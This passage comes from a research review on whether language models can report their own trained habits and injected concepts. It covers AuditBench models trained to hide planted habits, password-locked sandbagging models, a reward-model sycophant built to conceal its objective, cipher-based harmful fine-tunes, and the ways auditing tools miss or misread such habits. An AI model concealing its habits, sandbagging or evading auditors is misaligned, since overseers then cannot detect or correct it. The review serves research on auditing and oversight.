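A model's description of itself can also change as training adds a habit and then removes it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make a model misbehave broadly, then on data known to reverse the effect. The misbehaving models rated themselves significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did.

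How long the training lasts seems to matter. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on a decision task that gave them preferences. They found that with long enough training, models can begin to report these preferences accurately without being trained to report anything. Over the same period, the internal representation of the preference moved to earlier layers. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is represented where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use it. If they are right, there is a stage at which the preference already drives decisions but the model is unable to report it, and more of the same training removes this inability.

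Plain questions work much worse for the ordinary habits of ordinary models than for the habits these researchers had given theirs. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations to measure how often models behaved in certain ways, such as giving in when a user pushes back, and asked the models to predict those rates. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they saw the same items and were asked about capable AI agents in general instead of themselves. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

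These controls serve as the text-only observer, and the self-reports don't beat them. But Binder and colleagues found earlier that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, even when the other models have trained on the correct answers. The results may differ because Binder and colleagues fine-tuned their models to make such predictions. Blandfort and Pawar could also teach narrow self-predictions by fine-tuning, but this changed the behaviour being predicted, and the improvement didn't transfer broadly. The answer to a plain question about an ordinary habit seems to be mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave.

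### Predicting a refusal

Companies deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests, and models appear to predict their own refusals very well. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), four models predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received it in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each also came in two paraphrases. Gondil scored the predictions with d′, treating an actual refusal as the state to detect. The accuracies in the table are percentages.

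| Model | d′, all requests | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, usually answered | Accuracy, usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9 | 66.0 | 69.1 |

The last two columns cover requests near the boundary, which a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Gondil reports that d′ falls by 40 to 75% on these requests. For GPT-5.2, d′ drops from 1.78 on requests the model consistently answers to 0.51 on those it usually answers.

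Llama's results show why d′ and accuracy can diverge. Llama separates the two kinds of request almost as well as Sonnet 4 does, but it predicts refusal far too often and is right about only 68.7% of the requests it consistently answers.

The high overall scores are weak evidence of self-knowledge. Anyone can guess that a model will explain a piece of chemistry homework and decline to help with a bomb, and Gondil's main results include no outside predictor to show how accurate such guesses would be. The boundary cases are more informative because the response isn't obvious from the request. Their baseline is about 67% rather than 50%. Each request has three wordings, and a request near the boundary will typically get the same response to two of them, so a predictor could be right about two times in three by always naming the more common response. GPT-5.2 does no better than this baseline,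 and the Claude models beat it by about 10 points.

The size of the fall in d′ is also uncertain. When a model answers almost every request in a set, there are too few refusals to calculate a reliable hit rate, so the starting d′ is unreliable. Some of the fall must come from the model's behaviour, since no predictor can do well on decisions that are close to random.

### Models that confessed until they were trained not to

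*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of test cases for habits that a company would worry about. Its 56 models all start from Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted habits, such as flattering users, arguing against AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each habit in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the habit, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the habit.

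Before any training in concealment, all the models trained on documents frequently confessed. Most of the models trained on conversations did not confess reliably, although some of them confessed when given prefills.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to admit their habits. They used adversarial prompts and prefills to get confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and had another model rewrite each confession without the admission. In one version, the models with planted habits were trained only on the rewritten answers. In the other, which used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), they were also trained to avoid the original confessions. Both versions greatly reduced confessions, and KTO reduced them more. With 14 habits, two methods of training each habit and two methods of training concealment, there were 56 models in total.

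For the models trained on documents, this is direct evidence of concealment. They were able to report their habit, since they did so before the concealment training. That training added new weights without changing the ones that carried the habit, and afterwards the models mostly stopped confessing to the habit but still showed it. An examiner who tested only the finished model might well have concluded that it couldn't describe its habit.

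These models may have been recalling text, though, because they were trained on English descriptions of the habit. The models trained on conversations are closer to what an auditor would encounter, but it is harder to tell why they didn't report the habit. They may have been unable to. But the assistant in their training conversations was following instructions to deny having any quirk, so they may have learned the denial along with the habit.

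### What an automated auditor could find

To compare tools, Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model with a planted habit. The agent questioned the model and then made ten guesses about the habit, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. In the revised version of *AuditBench*, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat window and in 58.0% with the best tool.

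The best tools use a helper model to write many varied prompts at once, then collect the target's answers to prefills or the messages it writes in the user's role. Prefilling without the helper gave no improvement, because the agent tended to supply openings that the target would probably have produced anyway. If an examiner reports that adversarial prompting failed, the reason may be only that her own attempts were poor.

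Results varied widely by habit. On one model that argued against AI regulation, the agent found the habit in none of 16 runs with the chat window alone, 3 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle (a trained decoder that answers questions about activations) and all 16 with the helper-written user turns. The user turns also exposed the models that favoured Anthropic's staff, because those models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. No tool that read or changed activations helped the agent find that habit.

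The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers alone were the easiest to audit. Those trained on conversations and then with KTO were the hardest, and the extra tools often made the agent do worse on them than it did with the chat window.

These success rates don't measure self-report, because the agent can identify a habit by seeing it, without the model admitting to it. A model that flatters, for example, will flatter the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent reliably caught flattery and self-promotion in this way.

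One tool, honesty steering, did aim at self-report. It uses a steering vector computed from the difference between an honest and a dishonest answer. In the revised version, it lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads, the same mistake Boris made with a prefill.

### Training a model to describe how training changed it

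Chen's kind of fine-tuning won't work here as it stands, because an examiner who hasn't guessed a model's habit can't label the training data. She could instead train on other models whose habits she knows.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small fine-tunes of a model. Each was trained to bring up its own topic, but only when a message began with a particular code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these so that every fine-tune would report its topic when asked. On the remaining 100, the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 4.76 on a five-point scale for similarity to the truth, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. The question did not include the code, so the model with the adapter could describe a habit that was inactive at the time. Wang and colleagues had found that plain questions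 worked poorly in such cases.

The method hardly transferred between tasks. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22. When they tried each adapter on the other's task, both scored about as badly as asking a plain question did.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and much more varied habits. It works as follows:

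1. They start from one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and make several hundred copies, each with a known habit carried by its own small adapter. The habits include mentioning tidal pools in any context, adding errors when asked to correct spelling, always choosing the cheapest house and playing down fire risks.
2. For each copy they write a description of the habit in the first person, and pair it with general questions such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics.
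3. They attach a second adapter, the introspection adapter, which is the same for all the copies. Only this adapter trains, while the base model and the habits stay fixed.
4. They sample answers from copies held back from the previous step, grade them for accuracy, and train the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.
5. They attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask the general questions.

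The loss in the third step is near zero if the model gives every word of the correct description a probability close to 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. The model assigns each word's probability given the question and the preceding words. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over the description and averaged over copies and questions. The copies share the base model, the introspection adapter and many of the questions, so the adapter can get a low loss only by making the answer depend on each copy's habit.

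The fourth step penalises invented habits. Shenoy and colleagues pair an answer graded 7 or more out of 10 with one graded at least 2 points lower. They also pair true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated habits. They then train the adapter to make the better one in each pair more likely.

This training meets the requirement that held-out cases be other secrets in other models. It needs no prior knowledge of the target's habit, but it does require hundreds of models with planted habits. Although the procedure trains few parameters, preparing the data takes a lot of work.

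### What the adapters brought out

On *AuditBench*, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, including models trained with KTO not to confess. But one correct answer among many is a low bar, and this count doesn't include false positives.

When Shenoy and colleagues gave the adapter to the investigating agent as a tool, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs. They compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or changes activations, but the revised *AuditBench* gives different figures. Sheshadri and colleagues had discovered that in 11.2% of their KTO training pairs, on average, the answer to imitate was a message from the user. Affected models learned to continue past their answer and write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated every experiment, and the best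 tool now scores 58.0%. The adapter's 6-point lead therefore can't be relied on. The correct lead isn't necessarily 1 point either, because the 59% may also change on the corrected models.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. This attack is designed to make the training data look harmless or unreadable. An automated summary of the adapter's answers identified the loss of refusals in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for 7 of the 9 models. The answers never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce.

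The reward-model sycophant, which Marks and colleagues created at Anthropic in 2025 for an auditing game, is a harder target. A reward model is trained to imitate human ratings, and developers use its scores to train a language model, which can pick up habits from the reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit such mistakes systematically and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams in their game discovered this objective. Shenoy and colleagues used a version that other researchers had rebuilt on Llama 3.3 70B. Over 100 general questions, it reported 2 of its 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a habit it had generalised to without direct training.

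The model never reported that it was trying to please reward models, the objective its habits served. This may be a limit of the adapter's training, which taught it to name one habit per model but not to explain habits. The rebuilt model may also have a long list of habits and no single internal state that corresponds to the objective. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The omission is serious for an auditor because a list of odd preferences looks much less alarming than the objective behind them.

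### Claims of sandbagging

One test has an explicit false-positive rate. Its targets come from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models for a blue team to examine. Two were password-locked to underperform on certain tests. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give any of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

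In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and probes. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In the second phase it could also fine-tune, and it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance, as it had for Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

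Shenoy and colleagues attached an introspection adapter to the two sandbagging models and counted the answers that claimed any kind of deliberate underperformance. The rate was 33.0%, compared with 15.8% for similar *AuditBench* models that don't sandbag. Treating these as hit and false-positive rates gives a d′ of 0.56 and an AUROC of 0.59 for a single answer. Combining many answers from one model could give a stronger signal, but the sample would still include only two sandbagging models.

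The content of the claims also weakens them. They mostly followed the pattern of the adapter's training examples but had the wrong subject and an invented password. One example was getting current events wrong unless the password appears. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter may be responding to some other feature that these models share with its training examples. For comparison, they had only models with other bad habits and no harmless fine-tune of Llama 3.3 70B. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that the models could report their sandbagging.

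### Whether the adapter finds knowledge or supplies it

Shenoy and colleagues believe that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. Their main evidence is that a much smaller adapter keeps much of the effect. On Qwen3-14B, an adapter of rank 1 (the smallest possible) in a single layer performed 68.9% as well as the full adapter, which had rank 16 and covered every layer. Even adding a single vector at one layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38.

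The vector has a smaller effect than larger adapters, but it is better evidence of an existing route from the habit to the answer, because larger adapters have room to learn new things. The vector is the same for every model, so it can't contain a description of any particular model's habit. Anything specific in the answer must come from the weights that carry the habit and reach the output through parts of the network that were already there. We would expect this if the route existed and something was keeping the model from using it.

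The position of the adapter fits this account. Single-layer adapters worked best in the early-to-middle layers and much less well past the middle of the network. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapters switch the model into a reporting mode, and that this has to happen before certain later components run. This resembles Atkinson and colleagues' hypothesis about where a preference has to be before the model can report it.

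In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues started with two *AuditBench* models, one that favoured Anthropic's staff and one that faked solutions to programming problems. Neither had ever confessed under questioning. The researchers gave copies of each model an additional habit, different for each copy, and trained a new adapter to report only that habit. Every copy also had the *AuditBench* habit, so the training included no model without it. With the adapter, the two models described the *AuditBench* habit in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when that habit was added after the adapter's training. These habits are peculiar enough that lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation.

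With an adapter, larger Qwen3 models were better at reporting new habits of familiar kinds. Correct reports rose from 37.7% for the smallest of the three models tested to 77.3% for the largest. Without an adapter, the rate stayed under 10% at every size. Training on more kinds of habit also steadily improved these results. On the Qwen3-14B versions of the *AuditBench* models, however, correct reports rose only from 1.9% with one kind of habit to 10.0% with five, and then levelled off.

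The false positives are the main reason for doubt. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models that had none of the habits in its training set, the models tended to claim such habits anyway, and the problem was worst for the base model. If the adapter only enabled models to report habits they had, these models should not have claimed any. The adapter has evidently also learned a stock of plausible answers, which may account for some of its correct reports.

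The mix of training examples affects the answers too. In one comparison, including 100 models that play harmless experts in the training mix cut the rate of correct reports on *AuditBench* from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many similar harmless examples taught the adapter not to predict harmful habits. If so, the reports depend partly on which habits were common in the adapter's training examples.

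A vector can hardly store a catalogue of habits, so its successes are hard to explain as guesses. It is therefore reasonable to infer that part of the effect comes from latent knowledge. But this doesn't show that everything the full adapter gets right was already in the model.

### Wrong reports and a tailored adapter

Kutsyk and Zieliński measured the false reports on eight fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden habit and one without. They asked 100 general questions five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the habit. The introspection adapter's success rate ranged from 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into English replies to 0.00 on one that switches to French altogether. Their reconstruction of the data suggests that the first model, and another with a perfect score, were in the adapter's training set, though they couldn't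 confirm it.

Where the adapter failed, it confidently named wrong habits. On the model that switches to French, at least 99% of the answers described a habit it didn't have. Across all eight models, the share was 59%. Success also depended on how the habit was trained. On the French-phrases model, a different fine-tuning recipe for the same habit reduced the success rate from 100% to 10%. On one version of the French-switching model, plain questions succeeded 27% of the time and the adapter 13%, so the extra elicitation made the reports worse.

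Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model under audit, using that model's fine-tuning data. They run the model on this data and on neutral text, and take the difference in average activations as a direction that represents the habit. The adapter then trains on general questions about the model's behaviour, with openings that invite an admission. The three terms of its loss reward fluent continuations, reward keeping the habit's direction active during the answer, and stop the model from performing the habit (replying in French, say) when it should be describing it.

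The tailored adapter succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and reduced the share of answers with wrong habits from 59% to 29%. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe this as roughly halving the share, but when independent raters checked the labels, it fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

The examiner supplies the direction and an opening that begins with "yes", so the answers may not be self-reports at all. The adapter might only be summarising the training data, which the examiner already has. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points during its training and made an adapter for each, using the same data every time. At most 8% of questions succeeded when the model had barely learned the habit, and more than half did once it had mostly learned it. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned as well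 as on the data, which makes them evidence about the model. However, an outside auditor will often lack the data that the method needs.

Neither adapter is good at reporting what triggers a habit. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the trigger codes, and it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that naming a trigger may be harder than naming a habit because the model would have to run its trigger detector backwards, from the response to the input that causes it. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that even reports that named the right habit often included an invented trigger, such as a Spanish greeting for a habit of switching to French. An examiner who tests that report by greeting the model in Spanish will get an ordinary reply in English, and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have the habit.

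## Injected concepts: how wording and small edits change the answer

An examiner needs a comparison model to test a model's reports about trained habits, but can test reports about injected concepts with a single model by asking the same question with and without the injection. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the best-known test of this kind in 2025. The results "looked a lot like introspection", according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), but researchers still disagree about whether they showed introspection.

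### Lindsey's experiment

The method in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* starts with a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey asked a Claude model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it began to answer, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result roughly represents what is particular to bread.

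Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. In injection trials, Lindsey added a vector at one layer from just before the question until the end of the answer. Control trials had no added vector. Another model graded the answers. To succeed, the tested model had to report an injection and only then mention the concept by name. The order mattered because a model that had already started writing about bread could work out from its own text that something was wrong.

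Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. The publicly available Claude models made no false claims in 100 control trials, though their true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest concepts to detect. Random vectors had to be much larger for the model to detect any, and even then it reported only 9 in 100.

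The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injection. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

### Why detecting is harder than naming

If someone adds a bread vector to a model's activations, the model becomes more likely to write "bread". When asked what it is thinking about, it may start with "I am thinking about", a natural opening, and then complete the sentence with the word the vector favours. The answer would be correct even if the model had not detected anything about its own state.

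Bread has no such direct connection to the word "yes". To answer correctly when asked whether a thought was injected, the network has to get from the presence of bread to a different fact, such as that something in its activations doesn't fit the conversation. A correct "yes" is therefore better evidence than a correct name, provided the model answers "no" when nothing is injected.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The state's influence on the description must stay inside the network instead of passing through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in the state, not just translate the state into words. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

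An alternative explanation is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect an injected thought gives it a way to do so. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention bread without claiming a detection, but it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

### Twenty-four ways of asking

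In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it needn't recompute them for every new word. They injected a concept only while the model was storing its results for an opening exchange that they had written, and removed the vector before asking about the injection. Any sign of the injection therefore had to come from the stored results, because the model couldn't infer it from its own odd wording or react to a disturbance that was still going on.

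They supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". With a bare question, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An examiner who saw only the answers would need about 40,000 trials of each kind to have a good chance of noticing the difference. She would probably conclude that the model can't report injections, as she might have with the models Ferrara questioned.

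Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt. It states that the model can introspect, despite what it may have heard, and describes how stored results could give the model access to its earlier states. It also includes the abstract of Lindsey's study. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

The document's explanation seems at first to be what made the difference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried a poetic text, an upbeat text about gardening, a history of introspection in human psychology and meaningless filler, all of similar length. With the same question, none of these raised accuracy above 57%, compared with 70% for the document about introspection. (Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so 50% is chance.)

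But they combined each of these five texts, and no text at all, with four descriptions of what had been done to the model, making 24 prompts. One description falsely said that they had fine-tuned the model's weights. The document about introspection worked even better with this description, reaching 84%. Another description said vaguely that they might have made a concept more salient, and asked whether any concept seemed more salient. It scored 68% with no document and 84% with the meaningless filler, the best result of all. The team's summary, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, acknowledges that helpful information need not be true.

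The vague question is easier in one respect, since a model could say that a concept seems salient just because the concept is affecting it, without registering that anyone has intervened. This possibility, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recognise, makes the 84% weaker evidence of detection than it seems.

### A signal that fades before the answer

Even when the model answered "no", its activations often favored "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the concepts in layers 21 to 42 and applied a logit lens to each of the model's 64 layers. A preference for "yes" emerged at around layer 48. In runs with an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% between layers 58 and 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. An examiner with access to the activations could therefore find a signal that was almost absent from the answers.

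The researchers don't know why the signal fades, and they didn't test the possible explanations. Training on human feedback may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, such claims may have been rare in the text it first learned from, or the model may answer "no" by default when a question is unlike anything it has seen.

The activations also contained information about which concept they had injected. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled the list between trials, and compared the concept injected, *c*, with the one chosen, *r*. They scored the result by mutual information, which measures how much the choice reveals about the injection:

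I = Σ p(c, r) log₂ [p(c, r) / (p(c) p(r))]

The sum runs over all pairs of concepts. It is zero if the choices are unrelated to the injections, and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if they identify every injection. With an accurate description of the experiment, the document about introspection raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the logit lens identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

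This rules out noise as the only explanation, but it isn't independent evidence that the model detected anything. Yes-or-no detection was at chance with the prompt that gave the best identification. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such readings may show only that the injected concept persists in the network, not that the model recognises it.

### No standard prompt

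The same document had opposite effects on different models. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In every case, the models were given an accurate description of the experiment.

| Model | No document | Document about introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2 | 37.9 |

Llama's 37.9% is well below chance, which implies that, with the document, the model was about 24 percentage points less likely to say "yes" when there was an injection than when there wasn't. An examiner who chose this prompt after testing Qwen would have got misleading answers from Llama, which did much better when simply asked.

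So no single prompt can define the prompting threshold. An examiner who reports that prompting failed needs to list the wordings she tried. If she reports success, she also needs to say how she chose the wording and whether she scored it on fresh concepts. The document may not count as plain prompting, because although most of it is ordinary explanation, its opening contradicts what the model may have learned to say about itself, which is a mild form of pressure.

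Injection lets the examiner choose a prompt for a particular model by testing each wording on states she has injected. It is unknown whether the wording that works best for injected concepts also works best for a hidden objective.

### Editing the model instead of the question

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues found that the same ability in Gemma3-27B was less sensitive to wording than Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had found it to be in Qwen. Several prompts, including one that told the model to be conservative, gave moderate detection with no false positives, but requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection. Modifying the model improved detection much more than changing the prompt did.

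Earlier work had shown that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Macar and colleagues suspected that training to refuse had also taught Gemma to deny having thoughts, so they removed this direction. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections that the model both detected and correctly named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

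By the measures used for the four examiners, the edited model separates the two conditions fairly well, with a d′ of about 1.8 and an AUROC of 0.78. But its false positives could still cause trouble in an audit. If a state is present in one conversation in a hundred, only about 8% of the model's claims to have it would be true.

Removing a direction doesn't fit any of the four thresholds well. It changes the model, so it isn't prompting, but it involves no training on the state the examiner wants reported. It also damages the model somewhat. The edited Gemma became less coherent at higher injection strengths, so Macar and colleagues compared the models at a lower strength.

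They also tried a very small form of fine-tuning, training a single bias vector that they added to the activations at the same place in every run, whether or not they were also injecting a concept. The 8,000 training examples covered 400 concepts, and the correct answer in each either named the injected concept or denied that there was one. On 100 new concepts, the best bias vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 54.7 points. There were still no false positives.

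Anything specific in the reports must come from elsewhere in the network, as with the single vector that Shenoy and colleagues trained to make a model report its habits. The evidence that this route already existed is stronger here, because the false-positive rate on new cases is zero. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in reporting what it detects.

### How the model arrives at "no"

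To find out what was limiting detection, Macar and colleagues examined the 200 internal features that push Gemma's answer most strongly towards "no". They call these features gates. A typical gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as an injection gets stronger, even if the injected vector is reversed.

Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", each slightly reduce the gates' activity. Some respond to particular concepts, such as one for geological terms that becomes active when the researchers inject "granite". Others are more general. If their combined effect on the gates is large enough, the push towards "no" weakens and the model can answer "yes".

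Macar and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the gates. At the higher injection strength they used for most experiments, Gemma normally detected 39.5% of injections. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their activity without an injection, detection fell to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' activity from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model claimed to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. Resetting the gates affected naming much less. When the researchers supplied the claim of detection, naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming seems to rely mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

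The gates work only weakly in the base version of Gemma, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of trial. To see when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with public copies from each stage of training. The base model often reported injections that weren't there, and so did the next version, which had been trained to imitate good answers. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

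They then retrained the imitation-stage model in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Difference |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

The contrast between better and worse answers in training seems to be essential. The subject of the answers mattered much less, since training on any one subject produced some ability and leaving out any one subject preserved it. The model did not need to be taught about injected thoughts. It is unclear why learning which answers people generally prefer has this effect.

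### Whether default denial is concealment

Some of Gemma's denials meet the definition of concealment. Removing the refusal direction gave the model no information about the injections, yet it then detected almost six times as many. Gemma must already have had a way to report many of the injections it had denied, but training had stopped the model from using it.

Besides blocking reports, the gates seem to help the model tell an injection from its absence. They survive the removal of the refusal direction, so they are not simply part of refusing. A "yes" is informative because the model answers "no" by default unless it has evidence of an injection, and the base model lacks an effective default of this kind. Preference training therefore appears to create the ability to report an injection, while refusal training limits its use.

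The kind of concealment that worries auditors is also selective. The secret-word model of Cywiński and colleagues refused to reveal one particular word. There is no reason for Gemma to hide "bread", and different concepts act on much the same gates. Gemma tends to deny injected concepts in general, so it would be a mistake to treat its denial as a sign that it is hiding something.

It is therefore better to distinguish default denial from concealment, even when the denial blocks a report the model could otherwise make. An examiner can check for default denial by injecting a harmless concept. If the model denies that too, its denial of a hidden objective is very weak evidence either that it has none or that it is hiding one.

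### Detection without introspection

The simplest sceptical explanation is that injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that, in open models, injection made "yes" more likely even for questions such as whether the Earth is flat. If this explanation is right, a "yes" about an injected thought doesn't show that the model detected it.

Lindsey checked whether injection makes Claude say "yes" more often in general by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in affirmative answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. But such questions are an insensitive control. If injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 80, a probability of 0.8% rises to about 39%, while a probability of one in a million stays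 below one in ten thousand. On questions that Qwen often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection shifted the answer by up to 25.8 points. With several of the prompts, it shifted these answers more than it did the answers about injection.

A general push towards "yes" still doesn't explain all the results. In Qwen, injection multiplied the average odds of "yes" by about 1.5 with the bare question and by about 80 with the document, so any such push must depend on the prompt. Macar and colleagues also tested pairs of opposite vectors in Gemma. If an injection worked only by moving the activations along a "yes" direction, the opposite vector should have moved them towards "no". But among pairs made from concepts that Gemma detected well, both vectors triggered detection 23.3% of the time.

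Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more difficult objection. In Lindsey's design, altering the activations always makes the model's state unusual, so a model that detects only the unusualness would score just as well. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition that pushes the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering the activations. Four open-weight models often called this an injection, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection.

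They think introspection in a strong sense has two requirements. A report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce, and the model must represent something about those states. Injection meets the first requirement because the text is the same with and without the injection. Other tests of introspection don't meet it. In one, models learn to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' activations, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. Detecting an injection doesn't show that a model meets the second requirement. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, without representing anything about itself.

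Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own thoughts. They haven't tested whether the hidden signal in Qwen would distinguish an injection from a suggestive prompt. Macar and colleagues themselves describe Gemma's mechanism as anomaly detection, so their circuit is compatible with the objection. The circuit is more elaborate than a check on size, but a network could combine many signs of abnormality without representing what caused them.

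Part of the disagreement is about what should count as "introspection". Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, would reserve the word for a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. An examiner using the budget definition needn't settle this, but must say which state the model has reported. Several models can report an injection when the control is a run with no injection. When the control is a prompt that produces an equally odd state, the evidence from open models supports only the claim that they can report that something is unusual.

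An injected concept is foreign to the conversation, but a hidden objective learned in training may be normal for the model, so a mechanism that detects anomalies may not respond to it. Success at reporting injected concepts is therefore poor evidence that a model could report such an objective.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of this work and repeats the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller finds the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. Shiller still considers the question open because outsiders can't directly test the most plausible candidates, the leading companies' own models. This puts the burden of proof on researchers who have access to them. The suggestive prompts that misled the open models would be a good first test for Claude.

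## Injected pain: a state reported only after training

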